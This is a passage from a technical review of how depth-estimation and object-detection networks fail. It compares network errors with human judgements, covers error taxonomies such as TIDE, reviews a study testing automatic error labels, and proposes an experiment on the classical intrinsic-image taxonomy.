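Kubota and Fukiage compared these answers with 69 networks, ranging from the 2014 network by Eigen and colleagues to one from 2024. Some had learned from measured depth, others from stereo pairs or video, and a few were built on image generators. None had trained on human judgements. For each picture, they applied scale-and-shift alignment to both the human and the network estimates and calculated the partial correlation over the 16 points. They then averaged the results over all pictures.

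The average responses of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.887 on streets and 0.923 on rooms. An average over half the participants is noisier than one over all of them, so Kubota and Fukiage applied the standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), which gives 0.940 and 0.960. Most networks correlated positively with people, but all fell well short of these values. A single person would also fall short, because the values measure agreement between group averages.

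The networks most like people had intermediate accuracy on both collections. The most accurate networks were less like people and more like one another, despite their different designs and training.

The earlier study found the opposite trend, in which more accurate networks tended to be slightly more like people. But it pooled the points from all pictures and left people's answers in metres, so differences between whole scenes affected its main score. The newer score compares errors within a picture, so it is a better measure of whether people and networks misjudge the same surfaces. The earlier data also contained a hint of the same peak at intermediate accuracy.

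A network's similarity to people on images of rooms was a poor predictor of its similarity on images of streets. The correlation between networks' similarity scores on the two collections was only 0.28, so scores on one explain about 8% of the variation in scores on the other. Similarity to people is therefore not a stable property of a network.

Errors in the measured depth could account for part of this pattern. If the depth camera places a point 10 centimetres too far away, every network that gets the point right appears to place it 10 centimetres too near. These false errors make up much of the measured error of a very accurate network, so accurate networks would seem to share their mistakes. People's own errors are far larger, so the false ones would make up little of their total. Researchers could test this explanation with rendered scenes, in which the depth is exact.

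### Recognising a shape from another side

A person can misjudge distances in metres and still judge an object's shape very well. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested the perception of shape with a benchmark called MOCHI. In its basic task, an observer sees three pictures, two of them showing the same object from different viewpoints, and has to pick the one that shows a different object. The objects include chairs, cars, faces and computer-generated shapes that have no name. More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials on over 2,000 sets of pictures.

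The scores run from 0 for guessing to 100% for a perfect result. People scored 78%, and the best network, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%. In a choice among three pictures, these scores correspond to about 85% and 63% correct answers. Enlarging DINOv2 thirteenfold raised its score by only 12 points. But people needed time to outperform the networks. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second did about as well as networks.

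Two years later, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, closed the gap using VGGT, the multi-view network that reconstructed flat murals as bent surfaces in the illusion tests. VGGT outputs a depth and a confidence value at each pixel. Its training loss multiplies each depth error by the confidence and rewards high confidence, so the loss is lowest when confidence is high only where the depth is accurate. Pictures of two different objects usually don't fit together as a single scene the way two views of one object do. In each trial, the researchers ran VGGT on every pair of pictures and chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the odd one out.

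| | Score on MOCHI |
|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% |
| People | 78.9% |
| DINOv2, large version | 28.5% |

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant, even though nobody had trained it on the task. VGGT builds on the same DINOv2 network that scored 28.5%, so the single pictures contained most of the information it needed. Ambiguity therefore cannot be the main reason for DINOv2's failures. VGGT differs from DINOv2 in its training pictures, its training task and its ability to process pictures together, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most.

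Bonnen and colleagues also checked whether the same trials are difficult for VGGT and for people. They sorted the trials into 30 groups by how much higher VGGT's confidence was for the matching pair than for the others. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest difference and 92.5% in the group with the largest. People also took longer on trials where VGGT's answer settled only in its later layers, up to 4.2 seconds on average compared with 3.2 seconds for the quickest group.

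Averaging over groups makes such correlations look stronger than they are. The correlation between layer and response time was 0.80 across groups, but only 0.16 after the researchers allowed for VGGT's confidence. They acknowledge that the match in timing may reflect how hard the trials are rather than a shared method. Finding the same trials hard is also weaker evidence of a shared method than making the same errors. Each trial offers two wrong pictures, so a stricter test would be whether people and VGGT choose the same wrong one.

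### Distortions that depth scores miss

When people judge a network's depth maps, they object to faults that the usual scores overlook. *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* measured this with the distorted depth maps of rendered scenes mentioned earlier. Annotators saw a picture with a depth map and judged whether the map was correct. The researchers varied the strength of each distortion and compared how quickly people began to reject the maps with how quickly each score got worse.

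The display greatly affects how annotators judge the map. The usual display colours the reconstructed surface with the photograph, whose texture can make a wavy wall look flat. The researchers instead showed a plain grey surface lit from several directions, and a version with contour lines, which bend wherever the surface does.

People who used these displays were at least five times as sensitive to bumps in smooth surfaces as any of the nine standard scores. They also noticed when the depth was stretched and shifted, which scale-and-shift alignment hides completely.

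The researchers proposed a new score, RelNormal, which compares the angles between neighbouring patches of surface in the predicted and true maps. They combined it with existing scores, weighted to match human sensitivity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to people's pattern of sensitivities, the combination reached 0.97, compared with 0.81 for the best existing score. The 0.97 is not an independent test, because the researchers chose the weights using the same human judgements.

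The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In a rendered picture of an iceberg, the network Depth Pro misjudged the iceberg's size and the tilt of the camera, so it had a worse absolute relative error (AbsRel) than Metric3D V2. But it captured the shape of the surfaces better and did better on the combined score.

A score that matches human judges does not reward human-like errors. People presumably see a picture of a depth map as compressed and tilted, just as they see the photograph, so the correct map looks right to them. If a network copied people's errors, its map would look distorted twice over. Measuring how people misjudge the scene requires distance judgements like those of Kubota and Fukiage, because this experiment measures only which maps people accept.

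### Shared errors and their causes

The ambiguity account predicts that people and networks will make some of the same errors. The positive correlations fit this prediction, as does Kubota and Fukiage's indoor study, in which both had difficulty with mirrors, windows and ceilings. The large remaining difference does not refute the account, because people and networks may apply different priors to the same ambiguous image.

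The ambiguity of images could even explain why accurate networks make similar errors. When an image fits more than one scene, as with the room and the dollhouse, networks that learned from similar scenes will approach the same average guess as they improve. They will then be wrong by the same amount whenever a scene is unusual.

Other results suggest that training influences the errors. On both streets and rooms, networks partly clustered by training data, while convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids did not rank consistently in their similarity to people. The shortcut and data accounts predict this, but the evidence is moderate. Networks of the same family also clustered, and networks trained on NYU are usually the accurate ones on NYU's rooms, so accuracy could explain some of the clustering. Clustering by data also can't distinguish a shortcut from a gap, since both come from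 the training set.

Networks trained on NYU's rooms often made errors more like people's than their KITTI-trained counterparts did, even on KITTI's streets. Evidently, training on the right kind of scene does not make errors more human, as a simple version of the data account would predict. This may be because KITTI-trained networks rely on a rule about the ground that is tuned to one car's camera and that people have never learned.

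The benchmark also leaves out many of the most informative errors. To avoid unclear cases, Kubota and Fukiage placed every point at least 5 pixels from any estimated object border. They therefore did not test thin railings or blurred outlines, where networks often fail. Borders are also where one object visibly covers another, so a wrong depth order there would be strong evidence that ambiguity did not cause the error.

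Viewing conditions differed too. Participants looked at a small picture on a screen with both eyes, from about 60 centimetres, and two eyes can detect that a screen is flat. Some of the compression and slant may therefore come from looking at a picture and might not appear in a real room. Kubota and Fukiage argue that people compensate well for the flatness of pictures, but their experiments did not include real scenes.

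The largest uncertainty is whether people and networks use the same cues. Biscione and colleagues argue that agreement on ordinary photographs cannot show that they do. A network that recognises objects by texture can predict the responses of a visual system that relies on shape, because texture and shape are usually correlated. A person who judges a car's distance by its size and a network that judges it by its position in the image will also often give similar answers.

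An experiment could test whether people and networks use the same cues by showing people the pictures with pasted-in cars that van Dijk and de Croon used to test four networks. If people judged a shrunken car to be farther away, which none of the networks did, they would be using different cues from the networks, even if their errors agree on ordinary streets.

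## Whether a taxonomy of causes predicts failures

The classical taxonomy in this field sorts errors by whether the system misjudged depth, orientation, reflectance or illumination. Engineers more often sort them by everyday causes, such as "mirror" or "thin object". Either kind of taxonomy can sort errors that have already happened, predict where errors will occur in new pictures, or point to a repair.

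Sorting errors is easier than predicting or fixing them, because a researcher can divide any set of errors into categories. A category that fits every past error may still not help with prediction or repair. If a network fails on mirrors because their training labels were wrong, the label "mirror" describes the errors correctly, but training more on the same mislabeled mirrors would make the errors worse.

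### Errors in object detection

The most developed taxonomies concern object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name the object. The usual measure of a box's position is its overlap with the true box, which is the area both boxes cover divided by the area at least one covers. If a box of 10 by 10 pixels is the right size but 5 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 50 / 150, or 0.33.

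In 2012, Derek Hoiem and two colleagues sorted an object detector's most confident mistakes by each predicted box's label and its overlap with real objects. A box with the right label and an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error, and a box that overlaps no object by more than 0.1 is a background error. *You Only Look Once* (2015) used this scheme to compare two detectors, YOLO and Fast R-CNN. YOLO made more localisation errors than all other errors combined, while Fast R-CNN was almost three times as likely as YOLO to make a background error.

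Researchers can measure how much one kind of error lowers a detector's score by correcting all errors of that kind and recalculating the score. Counting the errors isn't enough. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) used the correction method and found that, for most of the best pedestrian detectors, localisation and background errors lowered the score about equally.

How much each type of error appears to matter depends on the order in which errors are corrected. *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More* (2019) removed one type after another and concluded that confusion with the background or with other classes reduced accuracy the most. In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) argue that this procedure exaggerates the effect of errors corrected late. When they swapped the order of two corrections, the apparent effect of background errors fell sharply.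 They therefore correct each type separately, starting from the original output each time, and use six types: wrong class, wrong position, both, duplicate box, background and missed object.

Bolya and colleagues also checked how design changes affected each type of error. The detector HTC refines each box in three passes and has a module for objects that resemble their background. As expected from this design, it named and placed objects better and missed fewer, but raised more false alarms. Another method, meant to favour well-placed outlines, raised the overall score by only 0.2 points. The breakdown showed that localisation had improved by 1.5 points while naming and background errors had got worse.

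These error types are useful for sorting failures and give some support to predictions about design, but they describe how a predicted box is wrong without explaining why. Mistakes in the reference annotations are also counted as detector errors. For one detector, bad annotations accounted for 50 of the 100 most confident background errors and 30 of the 100 most confident localisation errors.

### Predicting errors in unlabelled pictures

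Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, tried to predict Bolya and colleagues' error types before anyone had labelled the pictures. They trained an estimator to predict whether each box was wrong and in what way. One version used only the detector's output and the box's position and size, and another also used the detector's internal activations.

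Using the activations improved the identification of errors in 15 of 16 comparisons. It helped identify background errors, duplicates and badly placed boxes in all 16, but wrong names in only two. It usually made the estimated probabilities less accurate, even though they ranked the boxes better.

Nakaya and colleagues then used the estimates to choose which pictures people should label next for training, and compared this with choosing the pictures with the most unusual activations. In a test on driving scenes, the unusual pictures contained more errors (8,642 per 100 pictures against 8,320), but training on them gave a detector that scored 0.3 points lower.

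The evidence that the predicted error types caused the improvement is mixed. On the same driving scenes, shuffling the activations among the pictures gave a result 0.1 points higher than using the real activations. Across all training rounds, the method clearly beat choosing pictures at random in only two of four runs.

### Finding weak subgroups automatically

Other methods start without a list of causes. They search for error slices, which are groups of similar pictures on which a model does badly, and a person then describes what the pictures in each group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these descriptions are true.

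They ran two such programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a detector for everyday objects. Fifteen computer science students saw 20 pictures from each group and described where they thought the detector failed, such as on broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected pictures that matched each description, including ones outside the group. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on the matching pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on pictures of that object in general.

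| Source of the pictures | Descriptions that proved correct |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Randomly chosen errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically clear. Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two programs. All three students who saw a group agreed on its description in only a quarter of cases.

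Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the programs look for errors, so they may show 20 failures on pizza even though the detector works on most pizzas. To test a proposed cause, a researcher also has to look at the pictures where the cause is present and the model succeeds.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes this check in its method. A language model proposes descriptions, and a vision-language model scores how well each one fits every object, whether the detector got it right or wrong. The program keeps a description only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. It kept a description of dumpsters that look like trucks, but rejected one of very distant cars because errors did not rise consistently with the score.

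Zhang and colleagues also report improving a detector after their method identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as a weakness. They gave such pictures more weight in retraining, and the detector's score for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on bicycle pictures raised it to 28.6. That retraining was unweighted, so some of the gain could come from the weighting method itself and not from identifying the weakness.

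*CB-SLICE* (2026) groups a network's errors by the concepts the network got wrong. It applies to networks that first predict named concepts and then base their answer on them. Errors could be traced the same way in a depth network that first predicted explicit maps of reflectance and illumination and then used them to estimate depth, but ordinary depth networks have no such stage.

### The Vision Error Observatory

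Until 2026, researchers had rarely tested explanations of this kind on depth maps. Ali, Rayyan and colleagues did so in a November 2026 preprint, *Plausible Is Not Proven*, using a program called the Vision Error Observatory (VEO). An earlier, unpublished version used hand-written rules and seemed to show that each network design had its own pattern of failures. The rules agreed with a human rater on only 36% of 50 regions, so the group rebuilt the program and tested its labels.

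The eight networks are three sizes of Depth Anything V2, two versions of an older network called DPT, and Depth Pro, ZoeDepth and Marigold. VEO processes each depth map in four steps:

1. Align the map to the measured depth with a scale and a shift.
2. Mark every pixel whose aligned depth is off by more than a factor of 1.25.
3. Join neighbouring marked pixels into regions, and keep those of at least 25 pixels.
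4. Measure a few cues in each region and assign a likely cause, or none.

On NYU's 654 test photographs, the small version of Depth Anything V2 fails on only 2.7% of pixels, but these form 6,325 regions. Which regions count as failures depends partly on the alignment. Ali and colleagues use least squares, which Chen and colleagues found can inflate measured errors.

For four of the labels, VEO calculates

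score = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b) / τ

Each z is a cue, measured in standard deviations from its average, and w is its weight. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability, and τ is the label's threshold. The highest score determines the label, unless every score is below 1.

Suppose a region has one standard deviation more depth edges than average, and its other features, including its depth step, are average. For the boundary label, depth edges have a weight of 1.91, the constant b is −1.13 and the threshold is 0.33. The sum is 1.91 − 1.13 = 0.78, which gives a probability of 0.69. Dividing this by the threshold gives a score of 2.1. "Thin object" scores 0.8 and the other two labels score less, so VEO labels the region "boundary".

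| Label | Cues | Regions (NYU) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Many depth edges, large depth step | 3,015 |
| Thin object | Small area, thin lines in the picture, thin structures in the measured depth | 965 |
| Poor lighting | Hand-written rule | 744 |
| Textureless | Weak brightness changes, few corners, higher local contrast | 468 |
| Reflection | Missing sensor readings nearby, depth predicted too near, weak colour | 212 |
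| No label | – | 921 |

Boundary regions are numerous but small, with 8.6% of the failing pixels. The textureless regions hold 65.2%.

### Agreement with annotations

Ali and colleagues first compared the labels with existing annotations of the scenes. A region counts as a true boundary region, for example, if at least 30% of its pixels lie within 3 pixels of an edge between two objects where the depth also jumps.

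AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the agreement. It is the probability that a randomly chosen region with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen region without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two boundary regions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-boundary regions score 0.6 and 0.2, the boundary region scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

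The table gives the results for the small version of Depth Anything V2. Hypersim contains rendered rooms, and iBims-1 contains 100 laser-scanned indoor photographs. The tolerance test below explains the last column.

| Label | NYU | Hypersim | iBims-1 | Best single cue, NYU | Failing pixels left with a 2-pixel tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 34% |
| Thin object | 0.73 | 0.81 | – | 0.66 | 29% |
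| Textureless | 0.58 | 0.50 | – | 0.59 | 93% |
| Reflection | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 94% |

The boundary label does best, but the share of depth edges alone does just as well on NYU. On NYU and Hypersim, the label and the annotation use the same depth map, so some agreement is inevitable. Agreement is lower on iBims-1, the independent test, where people drew the edges by hand.

Most boundary errors are also very small shifts in position. Ali and colleagues stopped counting a pixel as a failure if the network had predicted the right depth anywhere within 2 pixels of it. In boundary regions, 34% of the failing pixels still counted as failures, compared with 85% of those away from annotated boundaries. Most of the boundary failures evidently occurred because the network found the edge but put it a pixel or two out of place, or because the camera and the depth sensor were slightly misaligned.

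The reflection label fails on rendered images because its most important cue is gaps in the sensor readings, which rendered images don't have. VEO labelled none of the 3,279 Hypersim regions as reflections. On iBims-1, the gaps alone reached 0.83. The label therefore seems to detect sensor problems, which accompany mirrors in real photographs. Another of its cues, a prediction nearer than the measured depth, may mean that the network is right and the measurement is wrong, for instance where the sensor measured through a window.

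The annotations predict where this network fails better than VEO's labels do. Pixels near annotated boundaries failed 6.2 times as often as other annotated pixels, and pixels on reflective surfaces 10.6 times as often. Pixels on walls and ceilings, which stand in for textureless surfaces, failed 0.44 times as often. An engineer who knows where the mirrors are can therefore expect errors there, though some of them come from the sensor. VEO cannot make this prediction in use because it needs the measured depth to find a failing region.

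### Agreement with people

Five people judged the likely cause of 300 failing regions from NYU without seeing VEO's labels. For each region they saw the whole photograph and close-ups of the colours, the true depth, the prediction and the error. Ali and colleagues combined the answers into a consensus and compared it with VEO's labels using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

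A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. VEO matched the consensus on 22% of the regions. The published κ of 0.053 implies that chance alone would give about 17.6%, since (0.22 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.176) = 0.053. On the regions VEO labeled, it matched the consensus 25% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer would have matched 33%.

However, the consensus is a weak standard. The five raters' agreement was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Three of them had co-written the paper, and the two outsiders spent about four seconds on each region. Many regions were thin bands along edges, which raters could reasonably attribute to either a boundary or a thin object.

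The raters' judgements and the annotations also supported different labels. Against the raters, only "textureless" did clearly better than its base rate. It was correct 50% of the time, while raters chose that cause for 23% of regions. "Boundary" was correct 28% of the time, not clearly above its base rate of 21%. Against the annotations, "textureless" was close to chance, perhaps because walls and ceilings are a poor stand-in for surfaces without texture. Until people can agree on the cause of an error, we can't tell from a low κ whether VEO or the raters were wrong.

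### Edits and retraining

If a label names the real cause, removing that cause should reduce the error. Ali and colleagues edited the photographs and compared labelled regions with others of similar size, depth and initial error. The table shows the change in absolute relative error (AbsRel) after each edit.

| Label | Edit | Change in labelled regions | Change in comparison regions | Clear difference? |
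|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Enlarge the picture 1.5 times | −0.015 | −0.006 | Yes |
| Thin object | Enlarge the picture 1.5 times | −0.012 | −0.008 | No |
| Poor lighting | Brighten | −0.016 | −0.009 | No |
| Textureless | Add texture | −0.018 | −0.033 | No |

Every edit also reduced the error in the comparison regions, presumably because the error in regions chosen for their large errors tends to fall after any change. The one clear result is exploratory, because the group changed the comparison regions after finding nothing in an earlier version of the test. Resolution also explains that result better than boundaries do, because enlarging a picture leaves its boundaries in place.

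The three unclear results don't rule out the causes, because an edit may fail to remove the cause it targets. For example, brightening a dark photograph also amplifies its noise.

Rendered scenes allow a cleaner edit because Hypersim stores highlights and similar light in a separate layer, which the researchers could delete without changing anything else. Error tended to fall more in regions that had contained more of this light. The rank correlation between the amount of light and the change in error was −0.26, or −0.24 with initial error held constant. This is the study's best evidence for a physical cause, and it doesn't depend on VEO's reflection label, which missed these regions entirely.

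In the last test, Ali and colleagues tried to repair the small Depth Anything V2 by retraining its final layers on NYU's training pictures, with the diagnosed regions given 20% of the total loss. As a control, they moved the same masks to other pictures, which kept the regions' shapes but broke their link to the errors. The table shows AbsRel on the test pictures.

| Retraining | Annotated boundaries | Walls and ceilings | All pixels |
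|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| Equal weights | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Extra weight on boundary regions | 0.113 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| Boundary masks moved to other pictures | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Extra weight on textureless regions | 0.094 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Extra weight on all failing regions | 0.095 | 0.047 | 0.048 |

Ordinary retraining cut the boundary error by almost a fifth, but adding extra weight on boundary regions cancelled nearly all of that gain. Smaller weights did less harm, though with the weight at 5% of the loss, the boundary error was still clearly higher than with the moved masks. The error on walls and ceilings did not clearly differ between the two.

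On the training pictures, however, heavier weights reduced the error in the boundary regions to 0.173, from 0.312 under equal weights. The network had evidently fitted those regions without learning anything general about edges. If the measured edges are a pixel out of place, heavy weights train the network to copy that mistake. Weighting had a better chance of helping the bicycle detector, which did badly on a type of scene rather than on a thin band of doubtful measurements.

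Ali and colleagues also withdrew the claim that each design has its own pattern of failures. The two versions of DPT showed no consistent difference in their mix of labels. Depth Anything V2 and one DPT network differed consistently only in the share of regions labelled textureless. The annotations don't support that label, and the two networks had also trained on different data. All the tests used indoor scenes, so the results don't cover streets, where distance and camera angle cause large errors.

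### Labels and the four quantities

VEO's labels mostly describe the conditions in which a network fails, while the classical taxonomy describes which scene property the network mistook for another.

| VEO label | Nearest classical description | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Depth jumps, and orientation and reflectance usually do too | Which quantity the network misjudged |
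| Thin object | None | Whether low resolution, coarse training labels or the scene caused the error |
| Textureless | Reflectance and shading hardly vary | Whether the picture contains any other information about depth |
| Reflection | Mirror-like reflection, which the matte-surface equation omits | Whether the correct depth is that of the surface or of what appears in it |
| Poor lighting | Illumination is weak | Whether the network mistook weak light for dark paint |

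VEO has a label for only one of Barrow and Tenenbaum's four types of edge, the outline of an object. It has no label for cases where a network mistakes the border of a cast shadow or a painted line for a step in depth, or a painted street for a real one. It also has no label for errors in orientation alone, because it covers only depth.

VEO's labels fit the three accounts of error no better. A boundary error could come from blurred training labels, a gap in the data, or from a shortcut that places edges wherever brightness changes. The weak results therefore count against VEO's labels and, by extension, against similar everyday explanations. VEO did not test the classical taxonomy, so the results neither support nor refute it.

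### Changing one thing at a time

Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closest to such a test in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*. They rendered 38 scenes, each with a main object such as a chair, a desk or a fish, and changed one aspect of each scene at a time, keeping the others as constant as possible. They tested nine depth networks on the resulting 13,693 versions.

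The table shows averages over the nine networks. The instability score measures how much the error varies between versions of the same scene. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| What changed | Average error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 |
| Material of the object | 1.77 | 0.31 |
| Material of everything | 1.71 | 0.37 |
| Thin bars in front of the object | 1.97 | 0.35 |
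| Camera rolled | 2.06 | 0.42 |
| Focal length, with the camera moved to keep the object's size | 1.94 | 0.55 |

Lighting changes, even those with strong shadows, affected the networks least. Rolling the camera affected them much more, as it did in the new captures by Chen and colleagues. Here the scene stayed the same, so extra sky or façades cannot explain the result. When thin bars covered part of a chair, Depth Anything V2 predicted a nearly vertical seat, although it predicted the seat correctly when there were fewer bars.

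One scene produced the kind of error that a strong prior would cause. The researchers added a bump to a desk, and UniDepthV2 returned a flat desktop, while Depth Pro showed the bump at slightly the wrong height. Desktops are nearly always flat, so UniDepthV2's output was a reasonable guess for desks in general, but people could see the bump.

The study has three gaps as a test of the classical taxonomy. It measures only depth, so it cannot show whether a network that misjudges shape also misjudges reflectance or illumination. Changing wood to metal alters colour, pattern and gloss together, so the material results don't isolate reflectance. The evaluation aligns the main object separately, which hides most of the flattening that the bas-relief ambiguity predicts.

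### A direct test of the classical taxonomy

A direct test would use rendered scenes in which one quantity changes at a time, and networks that estimate depth, surface orientation, reflectance and illumination separately. Before running any network, researchers would write down the error they expect from each change and the second error that should compensate for it.

| Change | Expected wrong answer | Compensating error |
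|---|---|---|
| A shadow cuts the light on half of a plain wall to a quarter | The paint there is a quarter as reflective as it really is | The light there is four times too strong |
| Paint makes half of the wall a quarter as reflective | The paint there is four times too reflective | The light there is a quarter of its true strength |
| A bump becomes a dent, with the lamp still overhead | A bump | A lamp below |
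| The room and everything in it double in size and distance | Distances are half of the true ones | Objects are half their true size |

Every scene would need a second version with a clue that determines the correct interpretation, such as the object that casts the shadow. Checking whether the clue removes the error would help to distinguish ambiguity from a shortcut. To test for a gap in the data, the researchers would add images of shadowed walls to the training set of one copy of the model and the same number of images of ordinary walls to the training set of another.

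Researchers should also test the changes in combination, because real scenes rarely differ in only one way and Nugent and colleagues tested theirs only one at a time. With four quantities, each either changed or not, every scene has 16 versions. Researchers should fit one scale to all the versions of a scene, because fitting each version separately would hide the error if a network flattened relief whenever the lamp moved.

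Finally, the predictions need a baseline, because VEO's boundary label looked good until Ali and colleagues compared it with a single cue. The classical taxonomy would have to predict a system's wrong answers better than a rule that always names the most common error, and better than a simple measurement such as a pixel's darkness.

Apparently nobody has run this test in full, though several experiments cover parts of it. Van Dijk and de Croon's experiment with pasted cars tested only depth, and Han and colleagues' experiment on the direction of light in training used a single test picture. Ali and colleagues removed one component of the light from rendered rooms and showed that the networks' depth estimates improved, but did not check their other estimates.
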